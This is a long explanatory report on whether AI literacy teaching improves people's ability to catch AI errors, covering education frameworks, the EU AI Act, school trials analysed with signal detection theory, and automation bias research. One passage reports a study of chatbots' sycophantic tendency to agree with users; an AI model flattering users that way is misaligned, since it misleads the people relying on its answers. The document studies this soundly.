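# Does broad AI literacy strengthen oversight or mainly spread capability?

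## What is AI literacy, and what is it expected to do?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill to understand, use and judge artificial intelligence systems. Schools, employers, governments and AI companies now teach it to people who don't build such systems. Much of the teaching covers generative AI, programs such as chatbots that produce text, pictures or computer code on request.

For example, in August 2026, teachers and principals in a high school auditorium in Charleston, South Carolina, watched Amanda Bickerstaff ask an AI tool for a map of the world. The map labeled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and it showed a country named "Africa" in place of Libya. The audience gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff, who runs a training organization called AI for Education, recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children not to "over trust these tools", as Gecker and Bynum reported in *The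 trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (2026) for the Associated Press.

The teachers in that room already knew how to spell Egypt, so they could easily see the errors. The errors gave them a reason to be suspicious of the tool, because its output can look finished and still be badly wrong. Spotting a bad answer on an unfamiliar subject is a different skill, and Charleston's course for students goes some way toward teaching it. The course walks students through a request for help with a research paper, shows that a chatbot may supply studies that do not exist, and tells them to verify every factual claim.

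Supporters of AI literacy courses hope they will teach users to catch errors and warn others. Some people expect the courses mainly to help users do more with AI, whatever their goals.

### What the definitions cover

Most academic definitions of AI literacy cover both using AI and judging it. Long and Magerko, two researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, drew on 150 documents from several fields for an early and influential definition in *What is AI Literacy?* (2020). They define AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people critically evaluate AI technologies, communicate and collaborate effectively with AI, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. Only the first of these abilities is about judging AI rather than getting things done with it. One of their competencies, knowing which problems AI handles well and which it handles badly, serves both purposes, because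 it helps people decide when to trust a system and how to get the most out of it.

On 18 June 2026, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission published a much longer account for primary and secondary schools, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Union, 2026). It contains nineteen competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft, according to the launch note of the same title (Rowe, 2026).

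The competence closest to oversight, in the first domain, is evaluating whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces. Beginners compare an AI solution to a math problem with the method their teacher showed them. Intermediate learners check AI restaurant tips for a visitor to their town against other sources. Advanced learners check several AI accounts of a historical event against trusted sources and argue for the one they would put in a report. AI literacy also includes the skills in the second domain, where beginners compare two versions of a prompt (the instruction a user types) and work out why one got more useful feedback.

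*Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the German edition of the framework, distinguishes AI literacy from the ability to operate AI tools, and says that simply interacting with the tools does not build literacy. But it also says that a basic understanding of AI can lead to more creative and effective use. So even on this account, judgment and capability (what a person can accomplish with AI, for good or ill) are supposed to grow together.

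Other definitions put more emphasis on vigilance. The definition in *AI Literacy in Teaching and Learning*, from the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE, includes watchfulness against "bias, misuse, and misapplication". LLRX's *Beyond the Tool* (2025) describes a critical school of thought that treats AI as a social and political system and aims for informed citizenship and ethical reasoning. Because definitions differ this much, saying that a course "improved AI literacy" tells readers little unless they know which part the course taught and which part the test measured. Students could get better at prompting, or at explaining how a chatbot works, without catching any more errors.

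PISA, the OECD's international test of fifteen-year-olds, will cover media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029, providing some common measurement. Students will spend an hour on tasks that include judging the credibility, bias and purpose of digital content, according to the AILit Framework's *Shaping Future Success*. The test won't cover deeper reasoning about training data and design decisions, because that is harder to measure in a large-scale assessment.

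### Who teaches it, and why

Schools are mostly catching up with students who already use AI. A 2025 survey by Google and Livity, cited by the OECD and the Commission, found that 88% of European respondents aged 13 to 15 and 96% of those aged 16 to 18 used AI tools for learning and creative tasks at least a few times a week. Gecker and Bynum write that most teenagers and teachers in the United States use AI for schoolwork, but very few report any formal training in how it works. Many public schools first tried to ban AI. A growing number now encourage students to experiment with it in class, partly so that they see its failures for themselves.

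Policy on AI in American schools varies by state. Thirty-seven states have published official guidance. South Carolina has not, so Charleston's district of 50,000 students wrote its own policy with outside help. Utah is among the more organized states. It created a full-time state post for AI in education in 2024, and its AI specialist trained over 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of the state's public school teachers. State law gives districts until July 2027 to adopt AI policies. Even there, a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider paid for a team that held more than 150 trainings around the state. Districts without such funding may well teach less.

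The World Economic Forum's *Why AI literacy is crucial for safe, inclusive and strategic AI transformation* says that both the United States and China have made AI a mandatory part of the school curriculum. The claim about the United States is hard to reconcile with Gecker and Bynum's account of state guidance and district-by-district choices. The claim about China may well be right, but the essay gives no grade levels, teaching hours or legal text, so it is weak evidence about what Chinese pupils learn, and in particular about whether they practice rejecting a wrong answer.

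OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also offer schools training sessions in how to use their own tools. The companies have an interest in people using their products more, but also in people not having bad experiences with them, so commercial motive alone does not determine what the courses teach. Many educators want more than product training. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, told the Associated Press that good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it".

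Employers in the European Union have a legal duty to provide training, though a lighter one than before. The duty comes from Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and deployers, which use the systems in their work. The original wording, which Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces, required both to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Commission then proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law. The proposal would have dropped this duty and had the Commission and the member states foster AI literacy instead, as the law firm Linklaters summarized in *EU Digital Omnibus*.

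Parliament and the member states kept the duty and softened it. They adopted the AI part of the package on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator's page, AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The German regulator prints the current text in the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*. Its three paragraphs come to this:

- Providers and deployers must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff and of others who operate AI on their behalf. They must take into account what these people already know, the context of use, and the people on whom they will use the system. They need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".
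- The Commission and the member states must support these efforts, especially in smaller firms, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.
- The Board, which advises on how to apply the Act, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

Two features of this law limit what it can be expected to do. First, it covers staff and not the public. In the consolidated text on Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Its definition of AI literacy mentions "affected persons", such as an applicant whose résumé an AI system ranks, but Article 4 doesn't require anyone to train them. Second, the law requires effort rather than results. The Bundesnetzagentur advises organizations to record the type, content and length of their training and who took part, and to evaluate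 it regularly, but no certificate or standard course is necessary. A firm can therefore comply fully without finding out whether its employees catch more errors than before.

### Two expectations

The argument that AI literacy strengthens oversight is mainly a civic one. *AI Literacy Is a Civic Skill, Not Just a Career Skill*, a November 2026 opinion article in The Fulcrum, calls on schools to teach students to "question AI outputs, verify claims, and think critically as citizens". The recital that explains Article 4, in the copy on Springlex, lists enabling "democratic control" as one purpose of AI literacy. Both reflect the idea that a company or regulator cannot check every answer a chatbot gives, but the person who asked the question sees the answer and can check it if they know what to look for. Across millions of users, this would add a great deal of checking.

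People who argue that AI literacy spreads capability usually welcome that effect. The World Economic Forum essay says that "AI literacy empowers employees to select the appropriate tools and utilize them effectively", and promises faster innovation and a better return on investment. It also cites a forecast that companies using AI will raise their workforce's performance by up to 40%, but that forecast is about using AI and doesn't measure what teaching adds. Its author also expects safety benefits and has legitimate business in mind throughout. But the argument also applies to dishonest employees, since someone planning a fraud gains from choosing the right tool and using it well. The pessimistic version of the capability view rests on that observation. Its strength depends on the size of the harmful uplift, which is how much AI adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what other available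 means already offer.

These expectations are compatible. The recital places "the greatest benefits from AI systems" alongside democratic control, and its drafters evidently saw no tension between them. It would help to know how much checking and reporting a course produces relative to the capability it adds, and in which people.

### Noticing, acting, being heard

User oversight, meaning ordinary users keeping a check on AI, takes three steps. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for sources and one of the studies it lists does not exist. First, she has to notice, most likely by searching for the study and failing to find it. Second, she has to act by leaving the study out of her paper. Third, she has to be heard, which means that she tells someone who can do something about the problem, perhaps her teacher or the company behind the chatbot, and that person responds. The same steps apply to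 misuse, for instance when a student learns that a classmate is using an image generator to humiliate someone.

Any of them can fail while the others work. A middle school in Kentucky sent its students home with a printed agenda in which Illinois was "Vitoiis" and the solar system had an extra planet called Marc. Gizmodo's *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use* asks why no human caught this before the agenda went out. The errors were like the ones the Charleston audience laughed at, and just as easy to see. The most likely difference is that the people in Charleston were looking at the map, while perhaps nobody at the Kentucky school read the page carefully. If so, a lesson on what AI errors look like would not have helped much.

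Because each step depends on the one before it, losses multiply. Suppose that of 100 users who get a wrong answer, 60 notice, 30 of those act, and 3 of those tell someone. If a course raises the number who notice to 80 and the later proportions stay the same, 40 will act and 4 will tell someone. These losses hardly matter for a fault that a million people run into, since even a tiny share of them will send in plenty of reports, but they matter a good deal for a misuse that only one bystander sees.

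The steps also help to explain why one lesson can serve both expectations. In noticing and acting, oversight and capability are largely the same skill, and both steps benefit the user personally. A programmer who can tell broken code from working code ends up with more working programs, and a swindler who spots the clumsy sentence in an AI-written letter ends up with a better letter. *A Socio-technical approach to AI literacy*, a guide for organizations on the OECD's AI policy website, links oversight and capability in two neighboring sentences, which say that a deeper understanding of AI gives users a critical view of its limits and that they can use features and prompts "to generate better outputs".

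They separate at the third step, reporting, which takes the user's time and mostly benefits other people. The school framework from the OECD and European Union leaves this step out. None of its nineteen competences has learners report an error or a misuse to someone able to respond. In the closest one, learners use feedback from users to evaluate AI systems, so they receive feedback rather than give it. Teachers are free to add reporting because the framework is not binding, but a course that follows it exactly teaches people the steps that benefit them without teaching them to report problems.

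### How to measure whether someone can tell good advice from bad

AI users can err by accepting wrong output (overreliance) or by rejecting correct output, such as an accurate warning about a medicine (underreliance). A lesson that reduces overreliance can cause underreliance. Ray Knauer, a Charleston teacher who attended the training, seems to have had this in mind when he spoke of finding a balance that does not "scare students away from AI" or send them running to it.

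Signal detection theory is a standard way to distinguish skill at spotting wrong advice from a general tendency to reject advice. It uses the hit rate, H, which is the share of wrong advice a person rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of right advice they reject. H alone can't show whether someone can tell wrong advice from right, because a person who rejects everything has an H of 100% and an F of 100%. Researchers who allow "revise" as a third answer have to decide beforehand how to count it.

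The theory uses a function called z to turn H and F into two scores. The function converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Improvement gets harder near 100%, so the z scale gives gains there more weight. Going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.1.

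Sensitivity, or d′ (read "d-prime"), is how well a person tells wrong output from right:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The response threshold, c, is how readily the person rejects anything at all:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The formulas assume that every answer makes the user somewhat suspicious and that wrong answers do so more on average, though the two groups overlap. Suspicion in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, and d′ is the distance between the two centers. The user rejects answers above some threshold of suspicion, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the centers. Measured from the midpoint, the wrong answers center on +d′/2 and the right ones on −d′/2, so z(H) equals d′/2 − c and z(F) equals −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c. A d′ of zero means that the user is guessing, while c is negative for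 a suspicious user and positive for a trusting one.

A hypothetical example shows what the scores are useful for. A user sees 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones, then takes one of two courses. One course consists of warnings and funny examples of AI failures, and the other gives the user practice in checking answers.

| | Wrong answers rejected (of 50) | Right answers rejected (of 50) | d′ | c | Correct decisions (of 100) |
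|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 40 | 10 | 1.68 | 0 | 80 |
| After the warnings | 46 | 20 | 1.66 | −0.58 | 76 |
| After the checking practice | 45 | 5 | 2.56 | 0 | 90 |

After the warnings, the user catches six more errors because their threshold has moved, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is unchanged. The checking practice increases sensitivity. A researcher who showed people only wrong answers would see 46 errors caught after the warnings and 45 after the practice, and would conclude that the warnings had worked slightly better.

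How much a user loses from a shifted threshold also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the same user sees 1,000 answers, of which only 50 are wrong. Before any course, the user accepts 10 wrong answers and rejects 190 right ones. After the warnings, the user accepts 4 wrong answers and rejects 380 right ones. Rejecting 190 more right answers to stop 6 more wrong ones may be worthwhile when the stakes are high, as with drug doses, but surely not for restaurant tips.

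## Do people taught about AI catch more of its mistakes?

Few researchers have taught people about AI in general and then checked whether they catch more of its errors. Two trials with school students come closest, and their results seem to conflict. In Estonia, students who read a short lesson about ChatGPT accepted almost as much wrong advice as other students and rejected more of the right advice. In France, pupils who attended a two-hour workshop accepted fewer flawed prompts than other pupils and questioned the chatbot's replies more often.

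### A short text and eight puzzles

The Estonian trial, reported in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), was small. Of the 72 schools invited, 10 took part, and the analysis covers 36 students in their final year of high school. Each student was randomly assigned one of two texts. The 17 students in the control group read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The other 19 read the same introduction and then a lesson, which explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave advice on writing prompts, and showed screenshots of ChatGPT's failures, including one in which it mistook the Estonian statesman Jaan Tõnisson for a wrestler. The lesson ended with tips to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and check facts elsewhere. It added about 3.4 minutes of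 reading.

Both groups then worked through the same eight math and logic puzzles, written for seventh and eighth graders. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four. A careful reader could find the errors. For example, one puzzle gives four people the ages 3, 8, 12 and 14 in some order, but ChatGPT's working gives one of them the age 6. Even so, 21 of the 36 students accepted that answer.

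Students first said whether they would use ChatGPT's answer. Those who declined chose from four other answers. (Puppart and Aru left ChatGPT's own answer off that list, so that nobody could decline it and then pick it anyway.)

Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group. With so few students, and only four wrong answers each, a gap of seven points could easily be chance. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The paper's title is therefore too strong, because Puppart and Aru did not detect a reduction in overreliance but can't rule out a large one. The evidence that the lesson increased underreliance is stronger. The taught students rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group. If the lesson made no difference,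 a gap at least this large would occur one time in forty.

Puppart and Aru also dropped five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, and they mention no similar rule for the control text. If this affected the results, it should have made the lesson look more effective, since it removed the least attentive readers from that group only.

### The same results as sensitivity and threshold

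The percentages correspond to whole numbers of decisions, which makes this trial a convenient worked example.

| | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Right answers rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 30 of 68 (44.1%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Taught students | 39 of 76 (51.3%) | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The taught students had a sensitivity (d′) of 0.37, about half the control group's 0.73. Their response bias (c) was 0.15, compared with 0.51 for the control group. These figures are calculated from the z scores of the hit rate and false-alarm rate, which were 0.033 and −0.336 for the taught students and −0.148 and −0.874 for the control group.

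Both values of c are positive, so both groups leaned toward trusting ChatGPT, but the taught students leaned that way much less. Their d′ is also only half as high, though this doesn't show that the lesson made them worse judges. If every decision is treated as independent, the gap in d′ is only slightly larger than its standard error, so chance could easily account for it, while the gap in c is more than twice its standard error. The lesson therefore seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT, but there is no sign that they got better at telling when it was right or wrong.

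A general aversion to ChatGPT fits the data reasonably well. Puppart and Aru doubted a similar explanation because they thought aversion should have reduced overreliance too, but overreliance was in fact a little lower in the taught group. If the lesson had moved the control group's threshold to 0.15 and left their d′ at 0.73, they would have rejected about 58% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. The taught students rejected 51% and 37%. Each observed percentage comes from 76 decisions, so differences of seven points are unremarkable.

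Students who rejected a wrong answer usually didn't find the right one. Across both groups, students rejected wrong advice 69 times and chose the correct answer in 22 of those cases, or 32%. Picking at random from the four options would have given 25%. Students probably made most of these rejections because something seemed wrong, not because they had solved the puzzle.

The timing data are consistent with that. The lesson did not slow students down. The taught group took an average of 1.56 minutes to decide about ChatGPT's answer, and the control group took 1.64. Students who took longer over the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru read as a sign that fast thinking causes overreliance. But students who took longer over the right answers also rejected more of them, so slower students may have been more inclined to reject answers, right or wrong.

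Half the answers in this trial were wrong, which makes suspicion look less harmful than it usually is. The screenshots date from 2024 at the latest, and models have improved a lot since. If the same rates held for 1,000 answers with only 50 wrong, students who had read the lesson would accept about four fewer wrong answers than the control group and reject about 170 more right ones. Real users might become less suspicious as they saw the tool succeed, so the figure of 170 is probably too high.

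Other experiments have also shifted people's threshold for overriding AI advice with little change in their sensitivity to whether it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares ways of displaying AI advice, not lessons. With one display, people overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice. With another, they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%. Sensitivity (d′) was similar for the two displays, at 0.31 and 0.38, but the threshold (c) was 0.31 for the first and 0.56 for the second.

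Asking people to be skeptical did no better in two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which people classified geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the session. Calls for skepticism tended to lower performance, according to *Study published: Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an announcement from the researchers' own project, TRR 318.

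Short texts don't always have this result. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 trial by Morrill and Noetel in which five minutes of reading reduced both overreliance and underreliance. A shift in the threshold alone would have reduced one and increased the other. Morrill and Noetel's participants were university students, and Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems common in earlier experiments. Neither point obviously explains the different results, but a sample of 36 may be small enough to account for them.

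### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French middle school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop first explained how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. The class then discussed common problems in AI answers and practiced in small groups. Each group received its own goal and first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary.

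Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems on topics the workshop had not covered, using a chatbot for help. The other 40 pupils did the same problems without having taken the workshop. Each problem came on paper with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the researchers did not tell the pupils this. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

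| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with information missing | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

In the first two rows, the workshop pupils turned down many more of the bad prompts than the other pupils did, and only slightly more of the good ones. This looks like better judgment, but the gap for bad prompts was not significantly larger than the gap for good ones (p = .228). The workshop pupils also had a higher average d′, which here measures how well pupils told complete prompts from incomplete ones (0.53 versus 0.28), but that difference was not significant either (p = .150).

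The workshop also shifted people toward rejecting prompts of both kinds. The rates in the table put their threshold, c, at about 0.62 without the workshop and 0.35 with it. Clerc and colleagues found no difference in another measure of bias, β, but the logarithm of β is c multiplied by d′, so β can stay the same if one rises while the other falls. Some of the improvement on bad prompts is therefore likely to be a general reluctance to accept prompts, as in Estonia.

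The results for what pupils did next were more encouraging. Pupils without the workshop scored about 4.3 points lower when they needlessly replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they accepted it. Workshop pupils' scores did not drop when they did this, apparently because they could write a decent replacement. They also asked follow-up questions twice as often after an incomplete prompt, and those who did so more often tended to write better final answers. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop did more to help pupils act on the problems they noticed than to help them notice problems, and the table is consistent with this.

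The study's design allows other explanations. The school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, without randomization, so those classes may have been better at science to begin with. The analysis also leaves out 46 of the 162 pupils who started. Nineteen had not finished all six problems, and the other 27 had attended the workshop but missed the test, which could not happen in the control group. Those 27 were about a quarter of the workshop pupils, and if they were weaker or less keen than their classmates, their absence raised the group's average. The follow-up result (p < .001) is strong enough to withstand some bias from these problems, but the difference in final scores (p = .040) may not be.

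Clerc and colleagues did not collect the chats, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they knew whether a suggested prompt was incomplete but not whether the answer a pupil received was wrong. They had confirmed that incomplete prompts tended to produce poor answers, and after the workshop, pupils' assessments of the answers matched the quality of the prompts more closely. This is decent indirect evidence of better judgment, but the study did not count the errors pupils caught.

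### Why both results can hold

The most obvious difference is time. The French pupils had two hours, about 35 times as long as the Estonian students' 3.4 minutes. They also practiced judging prompts and answers, while the Estonian students only read about it. Either difference could matter a great deal, but we can't tell from these trials which one does, because they differ in both.

What the researchers measured may matter even more. To judge ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle, an Estonian student more or less had to solve the puzzle, which a general lesson about chatbots doesn't teach. A French pupil could spot an incomplete prompt by comparing it with the problem on the sheet, without knowing the science, and could ask a follow-up question without knowing whether the first answer was wrong. A two-hour workshop can plausibly teach both of these habits.

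The Estonian students also could not use much of what they had read. They had been taught to ask several times and to ask for the reasoning, but they were looking at a screenshot. Those who rejected a right answer could not recover, because it was no longer among the options. With a live chatbot, some of them might have asked again and changed their minds, as the French pupils could.

A lesson may also help people get better answers without making them better at judging answers. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern with prompting lessons aimed at chatbots' tendency to agree with the user. The advice improved, but errors still spread. Reducing the number of errors that reach users is a real benefit, but it doesn't help them catch the errors that remain.

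The two trials are compatible with the fairly modest claim that practice can change how people work with a chatbot, at least two days later, while a few minutes of explanation mostly makes them warier. A much better test would randomly assign students to explanation or practice of equal length, then test both groups on the same right and wrong answers.

### Comparing people who already know more

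Other studies teach nothing and instead compare people who already differ in AI literacy. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) did this with programmers. The researchers fixed their predictions and analysis in advance, in a plan that the journal accepted on 16 January 2025, according to BISE's *Registered Reports*. This guards against choosing an analysis because it gives a striking result.

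The plan for *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* called for at least 550 Americans with programming skills. In each of three tasks, participants would write a short piece of Python code, see a version by the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, revise their own if they wished, and then learn how well both versions worked. On the second task, some would get good advice and others would get bad advice, which was code that referred to columns missing from the data file. The main measure was the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first attempt toward the AI's version. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

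Leffrang and colleagues found that AI-literate programmers took less advice, good as well as bad, with a larger drop for bad advice. In signal-detection terms, the larger drop for bad advice suggests higher sensitivity, and the drop for good advice suggests a lower threshold for rejecting advice. This is a better result for AI literacy than the Estonian one, where only the threshold clearly moved.

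The earlier findings that Leffrang and colleagues review in their plan are mixed. In a 2023 experiment by Pinski and colleagues, people who read instructions about AI handed decisions to it more often, by 14.1 percentage points. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who called themselves unfamiliar with AI were seven times more likely than familiar ones to choose treatments that matched its recommendations. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the AI in the Pinski experiment improved people's results on average, so relying on it more was often sensible. Whether extra reliance is good depends on the quality of the advice, and people who follow advice blindly will do well in a study where nearly all of it is good.

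Leffrang and colleagues could decide who got bad advice but not who was AI-literate, so other differences between people could explain any link between literacy and judgment. For example, people who know a lot about AI may be better programmers, and a better programmer will spot a nonexistent column whether or not they know how a language model works. The researchers planned to adjust for programming skill, attitudes to AI, age and gender, which helps only to the extent that these are measured well. The influence can also run the other way, as when a bad experience with an AI tool prompts someone to read up on how such tools fail. Even if literacy does improve judgment, the literate programmers may have acquired theirs over years of use, so a gap between them and novices doesn't show how much of it a course could close.

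### Asking people how literate they are

A correlation is even weaker evidence when people rate their own AI literacy. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once per question. They scored about three points higher than a comparison group that worked without AI in an earlier study, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. The pattern was the same in a second study, which offered 452 people payment for accurate self-assessment.

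Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in a university release that he had expected AI-literate people to be better at judging their performance. The release, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, also says that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and often just copied the question in and took the answer.

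Learning about AI may make people overconfident, but the pattern could also come from how the study measured literacy. The release describes the literate group as users who "considered themselves more AI literate". Participants filled in the literacy questionnaire after the test, and someone who tends to rate themselves highly will probably do so both on the questionnaire and when estimating their test score. The two ratings would then rise together even if knowledge of AI had no effect on confidence. A scored test of AI knowledge would help separate these explanations. Fernandes and colleagues measured how well people estimated their scores, which is related to catching errors in an AI's answers but isn't the same skill.

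The two school trials give further reasons to distrust self-ratings. Puppart and Aru asked students how much better informed they felt after reading. The taught students reported learning more than the control group did about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, yet they showed no clear gain in catching its errors. They did not report learning significantly more about its limitations, even though these took up a good part of the lesson. The students may already have known about these limitations.

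In the French school, Clerc and colleagues found essentially no correlation between pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI and their final scores (r = .01). With 116 pupils, that rules out anything but a weak relationship. But the questionnaire measures self-rated literacy only roughly, because it also covered attitudes, trust and perceived usefulness, and nobody had validated it for this age group.

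*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an AI literacy lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. Those who took the lesson reported higher AI literacy than the control group, averaging 55.2 against 51.4. Such a gain may reflect real learning, but it may also reflect new vocabulary and a recent reminder of having studied the subject. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, which matters when judging claims that a course works.

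*From AI literacy to cognitive AI safety* (2026), a study from Flinders University in Australia, surveyed 311 university students. Those with higher AI literacy also scored higher on a new scale of safe AI use, which covers vigilance, independence of thought and the ability to recover from failures. The relationship was modest, and because both scores came from a survey, some of it may again reflect how people like to describe themselves.

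The researchers then interviewed 12 highly literate users about how they checked AI output in their academic work. Even these users did not always verify it. Their decision depended on the stakes, how well they knew the subject, how much effort a check would take, and whether they would personally be held responsible for the result. Much of this is reasonable, since nobody can verify everything. Skipping a check because it takes effort is more worrying, because the answers that take the most effort to check are often on unfamiliar subjects, where users are least likely to notice an error without checking.

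## Why do trained people still follow wrong advice from machines?

Trained people follow wrong advice from machines in large part because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Researchers were studying why people skip checks decades before chatbots existed, because pilots, doctors and soldiers already worked with machines that advised them. Automation bias affects even people who know their jobs well and have the correct information in front of them, so teaching them how the machine works may not be enough to prevent it.

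In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defense missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents partly to errors in the automated system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) looks at air-defense incidents alongside others involving airliners and Tesla's Autopilot. It argues that automation bias can cause knowledgeable users to make "crucial and even obvious errors", but that training, design and better procedures can all reduce it.

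### Errors of omission and commission

Much of the founding research came from Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In their terms, people make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it.

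People make both commission and omission errors with chatbots. Citing a nonexistent study that a chatbot supplied is a commission error. Someone makes an omission error when they ask a chatbot to list the risky clauses in a contract and never read the one it left out.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Students who had only the flight instruments outperformed those who also had the computer. The instruments were evidently enough to do the task well, so the most likely explanation is that students with the computer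 looked at them less.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments up to that time and found automation bias in experts as well as novices. It also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, but some of the training experiments discussed below don't support so strong a claim.

### How checking fades

Parasuraman and Manzey explain the problem mainly in terms of attention. They found that people become complacent, checking a machine too little, when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

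Suppose a lawyer has ten contracts to review by evening and a chatbot that summarizes them. She reads the first contract in full, compares it with the summary, and finds no mistakes. She reads half of the second. By the fifth she is reading only the summaries and using the time she saves to write a letter to a client. Each step is fairly sensible, since the summaries have been good and the letter needs writing. But once she stops reading the contracts, she can no longer tell whether the summaries are accurate, so she wouldn't notice if the eighth one were wrong.

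A run of correct outputs gives people a good reason to trust the machine and makes checking feel like wasted effort. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

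| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half wrong. Their advantage came from experience in reading mammograms, and the review gives no sign that they knew more about AI. The Estonian students who could not solve ChatGPT's puzzles themselves were in a similar position to the inexperienced radiologists.

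All the radiologists saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their deference came from that good start. Some of it may have come from the AI label. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that merely knowing advice came from an AI led people to follow it against the available evidence and their own assessment. They did so even with real money at stake, often at a cost to others as well as themselves.

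People also defer more to an AI's output as it gets harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education. The review reports that showing people an AI's reasons does not reliably help, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations.

### Practicing with a machine that fails

If a run of successes makes people complacent, showing them failures during training might prevent this. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this idea in 2008 with 24 people who operated a simulated industrial process, helped by an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Some participants experienced rare failures of the aid during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the available information people looked at before accepting a diagnosis, which measures checking more directly than asking them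 whether they had checked.

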